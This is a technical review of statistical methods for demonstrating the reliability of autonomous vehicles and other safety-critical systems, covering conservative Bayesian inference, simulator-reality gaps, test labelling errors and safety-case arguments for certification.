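Most assessors couldn't justify a complete prior distribution, but they might be able to defend a single statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure probability is at most one in 10,000", based on how the developers built and checked the system. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and conservative Bayesian inference finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim after testing. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, trace the idea to a 2011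 paper by Peter Bishop and colleagues.

Write ε for the developers' target, θ for the assessor's prior confidence that the system meets it, and L for the less demanding limit that the assessor wants to claim. Suppose n independent tests all pass. A system with failure probability x would achieve this with probability (1 − x)ⁿ, which falls as x rises. We can now work out the least favourable prior:

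- A share θ of the prior has to lie at or below ε. A clean record supports these values least if they are as high as possible, so the worst case puts the whole share at ε.
- The remaining share, 1 − θ, lies above ε. Anything between ε and L would support the claim, so the worst case puts this share above L. It puts it only just above, because those values explain a clean record better than higher ones.

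The least favourable prior therefore has just two points, and the assessor's confidence after testing is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − L)ⁿ]

The same result is easier to read as odds in favour of the claim:

odds after testing = [θ/(1 − θ)] × [(1 − ε)/(1 − L)]ⁿ

Suppose the assessor's starting confidence in the target, θ, is 90%, the target ε is one in 10,000, and the limit L is one in a thousand. The odds before testing are 9 to 1, and 99% confidence requires odds of 99 to 1, so the tests have to multiply the odds by 11. Each passed test multiplies them by about 1.0009, so 2,663 passed tests are enough, compared with 4,602 for a uniform prior. An assessor who starts with 50% confidence in the target needs about 5,100. The two methods require the same number of tests if the assessor starts with about 61% confidence.

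With this prior knowledge, no amount of testing supports a limit tighter than the target ε, because the share θ could lie entirely at ε, in which case the tighter claim is false.

Zhao and colleagues warn that the least favourable prior depends on the quantity of interest. In the same example, an assessor might want the highest possible mean failure probability after 100 passed tests. Reusing the two-point prior above gives 0.0002, which makes the system look safer than the evidence justifies. The correct worst case is 0.0005, because its prior puts the doubtful share at a much higher failure probability.

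### Results for road testing

Zhao and colleagues compared their method with one from a widely cited study by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. The study calculated how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, US drivers had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. The RAND method requires 275 million miles without a fatality to claim, with 95% confidence, that a self-driving car is at least as safe as a human driver.

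Zhao and colleagues assumed a target a hundred times better than human drivers. Their conservative method requires 69 million miles if the assessor is 90% confident beforehand that the car meets this target, and 476 million if the assessor is 10% confident. The formula above reproduces both figures.

The advantage disappears once fatalities occur. The table gives the miles needed for 95% confidence.

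| Fatalities | Claimed limit, per 100 million miles | Uniform prior | Conservative method, 90% prior confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.09 | 275 million | 69 million |
| 1 | 0.412 | 1.15 billion | 3.88 billion |
| 43 | 0.872 | 6.40 billion | 78.9 billion |

If fatalities have occurred, the least favourable prior places the share θ at the lowest failure probability the assessor considers possible, instead of at the target. Zhao and colleagues set this lower bound at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, to allow for events such as a catastrophic tyre failure. A car that safe would almost never have a fatal accident, so even one counts heavily against the hypothesis that the car is good. A car that had a fatality after 69 million miles without one would need about 1.6 billion miles in total to support the original claim again.

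Fatalities also make the result sensitive to the floor, which otherwise makes no difference. No road test could measure the floor, yet raising it from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹² reduces the 3.88 billion miles in the second row to about 2.2 billion.

Zhao and colleagues also considered a software update made after the old version had driven 69 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, the old miles count in full and the new version needs none of its own. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, the new version needs about 19 million fatality-free miles of its own. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed, because the assessor had direct grounds for trusting the old version but trusts the new one only by comparison.

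### When tests are not independent

All these calculations treat each mile or demand as independent of the last. Salako and Zhao give several reasons why this assumption can be wrong. A car that drives into a failure region may stay in it for some time, or the first failure may corrupt the software's memory and cause more failures. The chained tests in subset simulation aren't independent either.

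Their model lets the chance of a failure depend on whether the previous test failed. It leads to some unexpected results:

- Without enough confidence before testing, a long clean record eventually reduces confidence in the system.
- A record with no failures can support a claim less well than a record with a few.
- Assuming independence is sometimes still conservative.

An invented example shows how the first two can happen. An assessor wants to claim that a system's failure probability is below 1 in 1,000. Before testing, the assessor considers three possibilities: a 90% chance that the system fails 1 in 10,000 independent tests, a 9% chance that it fails just over 1 in 1,000 independent tests, and a 1% chance that all tests in a campaign share the same result, with every test failing in 1 campaign out of 100. Only the first possibility supports the claim.

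At first, passed tests make the second possibility less likely, so confidence in the claim rises to about 98% after 4,500 tests. But the linked system has a 99% chance of passing any number of tests, while the good system would fail about five times in 50,000. So if all 50,000 pass, confidence falls to 38%. If exactly one fails, the results can't all be linked, so confidence is close to 100%.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, by Salako and Muhammad (2026), reports the same rise and fall. In its example, the target is one failure in 10,000 and the claimed limit is one in 100. If the assessor has any doubt that the tests are independent, guaranteed confidence eventually falls towards zero, though it takes longer when the doubt is smaller. Testers can reduce the doubt by resetting the system and drawing new conditions before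 each test, which is much easier in a simulator than on a road.

### When the records are incomplete

That paper, from August 2026, is mainly about records that show how often a system failed but not in what way. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. The assessor is 90% confident beforehand that the combined probability of the two failure types is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per decision.

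As long as no failure occurs, the missing detail makes no difference. Suppose, though, that the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. The number of further correct decisions needed to regain 95% confidence depends on what the assessor knows:

- If the record does not show the type of failure, about 10 billion are enough.
- If it shows the type, and the assessor can justify a minimum probability of 10⁻¹⁵ for each type, about 10 trillion are needed.
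- If it shows the type, but the assessor can justify a minimum only for the two types together, no number is enough.

In the last case, the assessor's stated beliefs allow for good monitors that never make one of the two errors. Under the least favourable prior, all good monitors are of this kind and the observed error is the one they never make, so the failure proves that this monitor isn't good. An assessor who has grounds for a minimum probability for each type of error can avoid this extreme result.

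The assessor with the poorest records thus reaches the most optimistic conclusion, despite using the least favourable prior. To correct this, Salako and Muhammad propose that the assessor calculate the guaranteed confidence for every possible combination of failure types and use the lowest result. With two failures of unknown type, the possible combinations are two needless interventions, two missed dangers, or one of each.

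The method still assumes that every recorded failure is genuine. If the monitor brakes, nobody sees what would have happened without braking, so an analyst has to reconstruct it in simulation and could easily get it wrong. The paper describes its reliability targets as illustrative and does not link them to accident rates for whole vehicles.

### How much the prior decides

One objection is that the conclusion may come mostly from the prior. In the road-testing example, an assessor who starts with 95% confidence that the target is met needs no test miles to reach 95%. For an assessor who starts with 90%, the 69 million miles only have to raise the odds from 9:1 to 19:1, which is roughly double.

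Zhao and colleagues reply that θ should rest on evidence. An assessor could look at earlier systems that passed similar checks, find the share that turned out to be free of safety faults, and lower it to allow for doubts about the data. This is reasonable for a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop, since engineers have long experience of checking such systems. For a new kind of trained component, there may be few comparable cases. The method at least reduces the prior to a few numbers that others can question, and Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation with every defensible value.

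A related approach, imprecise probability, starts with a set of priors and reports the range of the resulting posteriors. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to estimate how reliably language models complete tasks.

The beta-binomial update is a simple example. Suppose assessors agree that their prior on the failure probability should count as much as 1,000 tests, but disagree on whether its mean should be 0.0001 or 0.01. After 4,602 tests without a failure, the posterior mean is 0.00002 under the first prior and 0.0018 under the second, so the assessors still disagree about whether the failure probability is below one in a thousand. After 20,000 tests without a failure, the higher estimate falls to 0.0005, so both are below one in a thousand.

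The range shows how much the conclusion depends on the prior, but not which prior is right. It covers only the priors in the set, so an assessor who leaves out the pessimistic ones will get a reassuringly narrow range.

### Very small targets

In the early 1990s, Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, argued that testing alone cannot demonstrate the reliability that some safety-critical systems need. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is at most one per billion hours takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need about 340 years.

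Conservative Bayesian inference makes this only a little easier. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the system meets a target a hundred times stricter would still need about 86,000 years of testing. A more realistic test of 10,000 hours would multiply the odds in favour of the claim by 1.00001, so the assessor's confidence would barely change.

Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will stay out of reach, but argue that the method helps with less demanding ones, such as those for farm or factory vehicles in restricted areas. To claim fewer than one failure in 1,000 miles with 95% confidence, an assessor who is already 90% confident that the vehicle meets a target ten times stricter needs about 830 failure-free miles. The 3/n rule requires about 3,000.

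For stricter targets, most of the support must come from evidence other than testing. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means. Popov is more sceptical about current cars and cites research showing that their safety monitors are far from perfect. An assessor who bases a high θ on such a monitor therefore needs evidence that that specific monitor works.

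### Popov's objection to a single failure rate

Popov objects to summarising a car's safety by one failure probability per mile. Such "black-box" methods treat a mile on a quiet motorway the same as a mile through a city in the rain, so a company could build an impressive record on easy roads. He instead uses the update by parts described above, but also treats the operational probability of each part as uncertain and updates it from the miles driven.

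In Popov's main example, five cars drive 500 miles through five operating conditions without an accident, yet his method gives a more pessimistic result than before the drive. The mean accident probability, calculated from his figures, rises from 0.00229 to 0.00245 per mile. The accident-free drive lowers the estimate for every condition, but the most dangerous condition makes up about 25% of the miles rather than the 10% he had expected, so its weight in the mean rises to 23%. If the weights had stayed the same, the mean would have fallen to 0.00195.

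The increase makes sense if the 500 miles represent how customers will use the cars. If engineers chose difficult roads, the miles are not evidence of future use, and updating the weights with them repeats the mistake of counting tests chosen by a search. In a stress-testing campaign, the weights should come from separate operating data.

Popov also compares his results with conservative Bayesian inference. After the accident-free drive, the conservative method is slightly more optimistic despite its name. It gives 2.8% confidence that the accident probability is at most one in 1,000 miles, while his method gives 2.3%.

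Another of Popov's comparisons contains an error. For a limit of three in 1,000 miles, he reports 92.6% confidence from the conservative method and 91.2% from an ordinary black-box update with the complete prior. The conservative figure can't be higher, because it is the minimum over all priors that fit the stated beliefs, including the complete prior. The complete prior gives 82.1% confidence in a limit of three in 1,000, but Popov applies that confidence to a target of one in 1,000. With the correct target, the conservative method gives 82.1%, which is still above the 76.3% from Popov's own method, so his objection holds.

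Salako and Muhammad reply that conservative Bayesian inference guarantees the lowest confidence only for a given set of evidence and a given statistical model. If the records distinguish between operating conditions, the assessor should include those conditions in the model and then look for the least favourable prior. Their reply answers the objection in principle, but they also concede that the single-rate version can be too optimistic.

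Popov also calls the conservative method too "brittle" to be useful once accidents occur, a complaint he repeated in an April 2026 keynote talk, *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*. In his example, two accidents in 500 miles reduce the 2.8% confidence to about one in 750,000. The cause is again the floor on the failure probability, which he set at one in 100,000 miles. Evidence for a higher floor would make the drop smaller. The accidents don't justify so large a drop, because a car with a rate of one accident per 1,000 miles would have about a 9% chance of at least two accidents in 500 miles.

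More detailed models also have drawbacks. Strigini (2021) defends black-box measurement, arguing that detailed modelling "hits some serious limitations". Popov's method needs a prior for every operating condition, and it assumes that results in one condition provide no information about the others. He calls this a strong assumption that needs checking, since a single fault could cause accidents in several conditions. Under this assumption, the 2,000 clean tests in the earlier example with 100 parts support only a very weak claim. A black-box method makes the opposite assumption, which Popov points out is equivalent to treating every mile as if the car had driven it in all conditions at once.

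The language-model study by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues groups tasks into broad domains, such as law and coding, and divides these into subdomains, such as coding in Python and coding in C++. Results in one subdomain affect the estimates for others in the same domain, but not for other domains. For a self-driving car, tests in light rain might count as partial evidence about heavy rain but not about snow. The assessor would have to justify the grouping, because a car that handles light rain may still fail when spray covers its camera.

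## How do errors in the simulator and the operational distribution change the result?

A confidence level or error margin accounts for the limited number of tests, but not for differences between the simulator and the real world. Running more simulations doesn't reduce the error those differences cause. Four kinds of error can make a test result differ from what would happen in service.

| Error | Creates false failures? | Hides real failures? | Effect on the failure probability |
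|---|---|---|---|
| The simulator behaves unlike the world | Yes | Yes | Too high or too low |
| The operational distribution is wrong | No | Only if it guides the search | Too high or too low |
| The failure criterion mislabels runs | Yes | Yes | Often too high when failures are rare |
| The search produces inputs that could not occur | Yes | Only by using up the budget | Too high if p(x) gives them any weight |

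Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, surveyed 235 studies of simulator error. About three-quarters propose ways to make simulation and reality more alike. Only 61 report more than one kind of measurement, such as sensor accuracy together with safety outcomes. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that a more realistic simulator doesn't necessarily give the same passes and failures as a physical test.

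### A small error in the operational distribution

Suppose a runway detector fails on every approach shallower than 1.5 degrees and works on all others, and the glide-slope angle is normally distributed with a mean of 3 degrees. If the standard deviation is 0.5 degrees, the failure boundary lies three standard deviations below the mean, and the failure probability is Φ(−3), or 0.00135. If the standard deviation is 0.6 degrees, the boundary is only 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, and the probability is Φ(−2.5), or 0.0062. Increasing the standard deviation by 20% makes the failure probability 4.6 times as high, even though the detector fails at the same angles.

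Flight records can narrow the range, but only with many approaches. With n recorded approaches, the standard error of the estimated standard deviation is about σ/√(2n). If 50 approaches give an estimated standard deviation of 0.5, the true value could plausibly be from about 0.4 to 0.6, which puts the failure probability between 0.00009 and 0.0062. With 5,000 approaches and the same estimate, the failure probability is between 0.0011 and 0.0016.

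More records don't help if the tester fits the wrong type of distribution. Suppose 1% of approaches are unsteady, with a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees. The overall standard deviation rises only to 0.52, but the failure probability more than doubles, to 0.0029. A tester who fitted a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.52 would get 0.0019. The truck study's noise model had a similar weakness because it treated successive sensor errors as independent.

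With importance sampling, the tester can correct the distribution by recalculating the weights, without running new simulations. When the standard deviation changes from 0.5 to 0.6, a recorded failure at 1.5 degrees counts 3.3 times as much as before, and one at 2 degrees counts 9.6 times as much. The tester can therefore report the failure probability for other distributions too, unless they favour conditions that the tests hardly covered.

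A wrong distribution can also steer the search away from failures. Adaptive stress testing and Bayesian safety validation both favour conditions that are common under p(x), so if p(x) is too narrow, they may run few tests on shallow approaches.

### Simulated tests repeated on a physical car

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested two driving systems on a small indoor car. One was a neural network that turned camera images directly into driving commands. The other located obstacles with a depth sensor and then planned a path around them. The researchers ran matching scenarios in four ways:

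- The real car drove around real obstacles.
- A simulated car drove with simulated sensors.
- The real car drove while its software received simulated sensor data.
- The real car drove with its own sensor data, into which the researchers inserted virtual obstacles. They call this mixed reality.

The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car off the road, in the scenarios where the results differed.

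| System and scenario | Real | Simulated | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, obstacle on a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor and planner, obstacle on a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |

The simulator produced false failures for the camera network on one track and hid its real failures on another, so raising or lowering the simulator's failure rate uniformly wouldn't correct the results. The samples are small, however. If the real and simulated failure rates were equal, a split as uneven as five failures against none would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, but the probability is about 8% for four against none in eight runs and about 10% for three against none in three.

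When given the true positions of the obstacles, the planner completed all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones, so its failures came from sensing. The simulated car also moved differently from the real one, with a left-turn radius 45% smaller. Mixed reality avoids both problems because it keeps the real car and most of the real sensor data. But results from a small car don't show how well simulations of full-size vehicles match reality.

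*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) provides similar evidence for a robot that navigates using a neural network. It reports tests of the same perturbations in simulation and on a physical robot. Simulation predicted 67% of the perturbations that made the physical robot fail, while the other 28 had appeared harmless in simulation.

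Engineers' impressions are sometimes more favourable. In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025), participants in a trial with the robot maker ANYbotics said that the simulated failures matched those they had seen on real robots. This is evidence that the simulated failures were not false, but it is little help in judging whether the simulator missed real ones. In interviews for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), participants from several companies described problems with simulated lighting, reflections and sensors. A simulator may be good enough for testing a planner but not for testing perception.

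Some false failures come from a single fault in the simulator. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes simulated robots that had to place objects in thin-walled containers. The physics engine sometimes registered contact where there was none. After the researchers reduced a threshold in its collision detection, one robot controller's apparent failures on these tasks fell from 11 to 2 in 100 runs, while its results on 39 other tasks stayed the same. A second controller's apparent failures fell from 31 to 10 in 300 runs. The researchers recommend recording the simulation at every physics step, so that others can replay a failure and check whether the robot caused it.

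### When the same simulated test gives different results

A simulator can also give different results for the same test. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports that vehicles in the driving simulator CARLA behaved differently when the researchers repeated a test with identical starting conditions and events. Collisions and heavy load on the computer contributed most to the variation. This is a problem for stress testing because it looks for collisions and often runs many simulations at once.

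Whether variation between runs matters depends on where it comes from. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* compares a lift-dispatching system with a simulated rover. The lift system uses a genetic algorithm, so it can make different decisions in identical situations even though its simulator is deterministic. That randomness is part of the system and will also occur in service. The rover's results vary partly because of communication delays and rounding in calculations. A tester who treats variation from these sources as the rover's own behaviour may get the wrong failure probability.

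A guided search can report false failures caused by random variation in the simulator. Suppose the simulator randomly makes 1% of good runs fail. A search that tries 1,000 harmless inputs will then report about ten failures. If the tester repeats each of those ten once, there is about a 10% chance that any of them fails again. Randomness can also make a real failure pass, and a search that repeats only its failures won't correct this.

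Repeating a scenario also takes time. The CARLA scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) took about 13 minutes each, so ten repeats would take over two hours. Comparing several simulators instead, as in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, should also reduce false failures, but it can discard a real failure that only one simulator reproduces.

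### Runs with the wrong label

Even a perfect simulation gives misleading results if the failure criterion is wrong. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) describes a simulated two-armed robot that passes a cube from one arm to the other or inserts a peg into a socket. A simple check based on the robot's joint sensors decides whether it has succeeded, but the check sometimes reports success when the object positions recorded by the simulator show that the task failed. Joint-sensor data was enough to detect almost all such errors in the cube task, but detecting them in the peg task also required camera images.

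Mislabelling distorts the estimate most when failures are rare. If the criterion misses a share m of real failures and wrongly marks a share f of good runs as failures, the share of runs it marks as failures is

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

where p is the true failure probability. Suppose p is 0.0001, the criterion misses 10% of failures, and it wrongly marks one good run in 1,000. It then marks about 0.0011 of all runs, 11 times the true failure probability, and over 90% of those are false. Reviewing every marked run removes the false failures and brings the estimate down to 0.00009. The missed failures remain hidden among the passes. Conservative Bayesian inference with incomplete records doesn't solve this either, because it assumes that every recorded failure is genuine.

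A correctly labelled pass can also be poor evidence. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* gives the example of two cars approaching a merge at the same constant speed. If the zone in which they could collide extends 5 metres either side of the merge, they can collide only if their distances from the merge differ by 10 metres or less. At any greater difference, the car under test passes even if its software ignores the other car. The study therefore recommends tests that the car would fail if it kept its initial speed.

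### Inputs that could not occur

A search may place two cars in the same space or generate readings that no sensor would produce. Any failure it finds on such inputs is false. If p(x) correctly assigns these inputs zero probability, they don't affect a weighted estimate, but they still use up simulations.

A situation that no software could handle may well occur. In the invented braking example, a car travelling at v metres per second would need v²/16 metres to stop even without its half-second delay. Over the ranges of speed and distance used there, about 42% of the collisions would happen even if the car braked instantly, so they are no reason to change when the software starts braking.

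*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* gives a way to exclude such cases for merges and junctions. A test is fair if the car can either stop before the point where its path meets the other vehicle's, or get through before the other vehicle arrives and then stop behind any traffic ahead. Checking this requires measurements of how quickly the car can accelerate and brake.

The study also argues that a collision caused by another driver who ignores a stop sign shouldn't count as a failure of the autopilot. That is a reasonable way to assign blame, but drivers do ignore stop signs, so an estimate of how often the car will collide has to include these collisions. Removing every such test would make the estimate too low and hide cases where the autopilot had time to brake but didn't.

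### Passing a harder test but failing an easier one

Engineers often test a machine in the worst conditions it should be able to handle and infer that it can handle easier ones. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* checked this inference on eight openly available autopilots. Four were modular, with separate parts for tasks such as perception and planning, and four used end-to-end neural networks. The tests covered merges, lane changes and junctions with yield signs or traffic lights.

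In each test, another vehicle approached at the speed limit while a third stood still beyond the point where the paths met. The researchers varied the distances to both. Moving either vehicle farther away makes the test easier, because any manoeuvre that was safe before is still safe.

Five of the eight autopilots (all four end-to-end systems and one modular system, Apollo) passed a harder test and then failed an easier one. These failures made up 1.7% to 7.3% of the tests in the scenario types where they occurred. Random variation between runs could produce some of these results, so an engineer should repeat both tests before attributing the failure to the autopilot.

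The autopilots' behaviour also depended on how they had reached a situation. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop from 27.5 metres per second when it started braking at that speed than when it had started at 30 and slowed to 27.5. For Autoware, another modular system, the difference was 22 metres. Seven of the eight autopilots were inconsistent in this way when braking, and all eight when accelerating. In one test, the Carla autopilot accelerated safely through a junction. When the researchers started a new test partway through that manoeuvre, it accelerated less and collided with the other vehicle.

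Anyone arguing from worst cases therefore needs separate evidence that a system that passes a harder test will also pass an easier one. The upper bound described earlier for systems that get steadily worse relies on this assumption, so for five of these autopilots it could leave out real failures and be too low. A tester can check the easier conditions by sampling them at random. By the 3/n rule, about 175 passes with no failures would show with 95% confidence that the system fails in fewer than 1.7% of those conditions. Worst-case tests are still a good way to find failures.

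### Repeating selected tests in the world

The most direct check on a simulator is to repeat some of its tests physically. Testers naturally choose simulated failures, but they also need to repeat passes, because the real failure probability is

P(simulated failure) × P(real failure | simulated failure) + P(simulated pass) × P(real failure | simulated pass)

Suppose the simulator gives a failure probability of 0.001 and 60% of its failures recur on a test track. These failures contribute 0.0006 to the failure probability on the track. If one in 200 simulated passes fails on the track, those cases add about 0.005, more than eight times as much. Repeating 100 randomly chosen passes on the track without a failure would only show that this second contribution is below about 3%. A small set of physical tests can therefore reveal a poor simulator but can't confirm a very low failure probability.

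Physical tests can also improve the simulator. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes SimEX, in which a software agent uses a few physical trials to correct a simulator and then uses the simulator to diagnose failures and test repairs. The paper also notes that researchers rarely measure whether a pass in simulation carries over to the robot.

### Using correlated results from two platforms

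If simulated and physical results tend to agree, simulations can make an estimate from physical tests more precise. The tester runs n tests on both platforms and k more in simulation only, all drawn from the operational distribution. Write r for a physical result and s for a simulated one, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The estimate is

average of (r − βs) over the n paired tests + β × average of s over the k extra tests

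The two terms with β cancel on average, so for any fixed β the estimate is unbiased even if the simulator is wrong. The variance is smallest when β is [k/(n + k)] × Cov(r, s)/Var(s). It then equals the variance of the plain physical estimate multiplied by 1 − ρ²k/(n + k), where ρ is the correlation between r and s.

Suppose 100 paired tests produce 8 physical failures and 12 simulated ones, with 7 tests failing on both platforms. In 10,000 further simulations, only 10% fail, so the paired tests were evidently a little harder than usual. With β at about 0.57, the estimated physical failure rate falls from 8% to 6.9%. The correlation is about 0.68, which makes the estimate as precise as one from about 187 physical tests. With a correlation of 0.15, the simulations would add only as much precision as two extra physical tests. If failures were very rare, the paired tests would probably include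 no physical failures, and the tester couldn't measure the correlation.

*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, from August 2026, adapts this formula to search for failures. It pairs a fast "proxy" with a slower "target" in four experiments:

| Task | Proxy | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a car's path | Playback of a recorded drive | Simulation that reacts to the planner |
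| Grasping objects | One simulator | Another simulator with different visuals |
| Four-legged robot | Simulated robot | Physical robot |
| Detecting vehicles | Synthetic images | Real images of the same kind of scene |

Only the experiment with the four-legged robot compares simulation with new physical runs. The formula uses physical results only indirectly, through a surrogate model trained on the target tests so far. The surrogate predicts the target result for conditions near each candidate, and the method combines those predictions with proxy results. This reduces random error in the prediction, but the researchers state that it doesn't remove the surrogate's bias. The method then chooses candidates that differ from earlier tests and are predicted to fail.

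On the physical robot, about 60% of the new method's tests were failures, compared with 50% for a rival method, but with only two repetitions this difference could easily be due to chance. The proxy helped most clearly on the vehicle images, where its correlation with the surrogate was about 0.5. There, 24% of tests found a failure with the proxy and 17% without it. In path planning, the correlation in failure regions was only about 0.15, and the proxy helped little. As with other guided searches, none of these percentages is a failure probability.

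### Checking a vision system in a new environment

A vision system may also meet a different environment from the one in which engineers tested it. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, propose a guarantee that takes this into account. Their method has three steps:

1. Divide the possible states of the system, such as its positions, into small tiles. Record how often the vision system makes each size of error in each tile, and calculate confidence intervals for those probabilities.
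2. Use a model checker to find the least favourable probabilities within the intervals. This gives a lower limit on the chance that the system meets its requirement.
3. Collect data in the new environment and update a Dirichlet distribution for each tile, which extends the beta distribution to more than two outcomes. Then calculate the probability that the new error rates lie within the old intervals.

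The result gives the probability that the old model fits the new environment and the level of safety guaranteed if it does. Wider intervals raise that probability but lower the guaranteed level of safety.

Peper and colleagues tried the method on a simulated agent that moves towards a target whose position it can only estimate. In four data sets from the original environment, the probability of a fit with the model was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten environments with a large constant error added to the estimates, it was zero. But the agent's success rate also fell from 100% to about 50% or less in those ten, so counting failures would have revealed the change too. They left out smaller shifts because they couldn't establish whether those environments lay outside the model.

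The reported probabilities are also medians over the tiles, so up to half the tiles may fit less well. The formal guarantee requires the whole model to fit. Since the method updates each tile separately, the probability that the whole model fits is the product of the probabilities for all tiles. With 100 tiles at 0.99 each, it would be about 37%.

The guarantee also depends on the size of the tiles. When Peper and colleagues halved the tile width from 1 to 0.5, the guaranteed chance of success rose from 0.036 to 0.9998, although the agent hadn't changed. Their other test, a simulated car that climbs a hill using noisy images, was also a small problem with two state variables. The method would need far more tiles for a real aircraft or car.

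## What can this evidence contribute to certification?

Certification is a regulator's formal decision that a design is safe enough for a stated use. The regulator can base it on how the developers worked or on an argument about the finished system.

Under approval by prescribed process, a regulator or standards body lists the steps developers must carry out and the records they must keep. For conventional aircraft software, engineers write detailed requirements, trace each piece of code to a requirement, and test the code against it. The more harm a failure could cause, the more of this work they must do. Nobody estimates how often the software will fail, because the approach assumes that careful work leaves few dangerous faults.

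A trained component doesn't fit this process well. *ARP6983 / ED-324*, a 2025 presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, which both write aviation standards, explains that people can't directly understand a trained model's design or trace its details to what the model is supposed to do.

Approval by safety case starts from a claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe on these roads". The developer supplies evidence and an argument that the evidence supports the claim, and the regulator judges whether the argument holds. Developers can choose evidence that suits a trained component, including stress tests, but they can also leave out evidence that doesn't help them. The US consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) warned NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator, that a safety case without independent evaluation could become a "documentation exercise", with the manufacturer alone deciding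 whether its vehicle is safe enough.

### Trying to refute a safety claim

A developer can present a stress test as a serious attempt to disprove the safety claim. One genuine failure refutes the claim that a detector finds the runway on every approach between 2 and 4 degrees. Assessors would also need to know how common such failures are before they could refute the claim that the detector misses fewer than one runway in 1,000.

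If the search finds nothing, its value depends on how likely it was to find a failure that existed. Let h be the assessor's probability, before the search, that the system has a failure region of a certain kind, and c the chance that the search would find such a region. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that the region exists is

h(1 − c) / [h(1 − c) + 1 − h]

If h is 50%, the probability falls to 17% when c is 80%, but only to 47% when c is 10%.

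A tester can estimate c by planting failures. For example, an engineer could alter the detector so that it misses the runway in one small region, and a colleague who doesn't know where the region is could run the search. If the search finds 18 of 20 regions planted this way, c is at least 72% with 95% confidence. This figure applies to real failures only if they are about as easy to find as the planted ones, so planting only large regions would make the estimate too high.

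Repairs can also make a clean result misleading. A developer who fixes every failure a search finds and then repeats the same search will often end up finding none, even if failures remain in regions the search rarely samples. The assessor can guard against this by running a search method the developer hasn't used.

### Setting operating limits and monitors

Stress tests can also show where a system should not operate. Suppose a runway detector fails on all approaches steeper than 4 degrees, which make up 2.3% of approaches, and the operator bans them. If the aircraft measures its approach angle with a standard error of 0.1 degrees, it will sometimes accept an approach that is too steep.

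| Highest measured angle allowed | Approaches refused | Approaches above 4° accepted by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0° | 2.5% | 0.34% |
| 3.8° | 5.8% | 0.008% |

The stricter limit reduces the number of dangerous approaches by a factor of about 40 but more than doubles the number of refusals. Neither limit would help with a narrow band of failures around 3.5 degrees that the tests had missed.

A runtime monitor can apply such limits during the approach and break off the landing. A monitor that only recognises known failure regions misses failures in regions that the search did not find. The rules that Jodat and colleagues learned from tests, for example, missed about one in eight failing inputs. A monitor that compares the detected runway with the position from satellite navigation could also catch failures that nobody had found in testing.

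### Comparing a number with a target

An estimated failure probability is useful to a regulator only if it measures the same thing as the regulator's target. Moss and colleagues estimated the runway detector's failure probability at 0.0058. Each of their tests used one image, taken at one angle and distance, but a landing involves a long series of images. If misses were independent, 44% of landings with 100 images would include at least one miss. If misses depended mainly on the angle, fewer landings would include a miss, but in those landings the detector could miss the runway for most of the approach. To compare the result with a target per landing, the tester would have to simulate whole landings.

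In addition, the target may apply to an accident, while the estimate covers failures of one component. If that component fails to detect a runway, this causes an accident only if the rest of the aircraft doesn't compensate for the error.

### A sample argument for the runway detector

Suppose a developer wants to claim that the aircraft will lose sight of the runway but continue its approach in at most one landing in 100,000. This target and the figures in the table are invented.

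| Step | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Losing the runway is the only dangerous error | Analysis of how each type of error would affect the landing | The detector never marks a runway in the wrong place badly enough to matter |
| Simulated images give the same results as real ones | Real flights that repeat simulated passes as well as failures | The flights cover the runways, light and weather that the aircraft will meet |
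| The simulated approaches are as common as in service | Flight records | Future approaches will resemble the recorded ones |
| The detector loses the runway in at most 1 landing in 200 | Weighted sampling of whole landings, after a search for failure regions | The sampling has not missed an important failure region |
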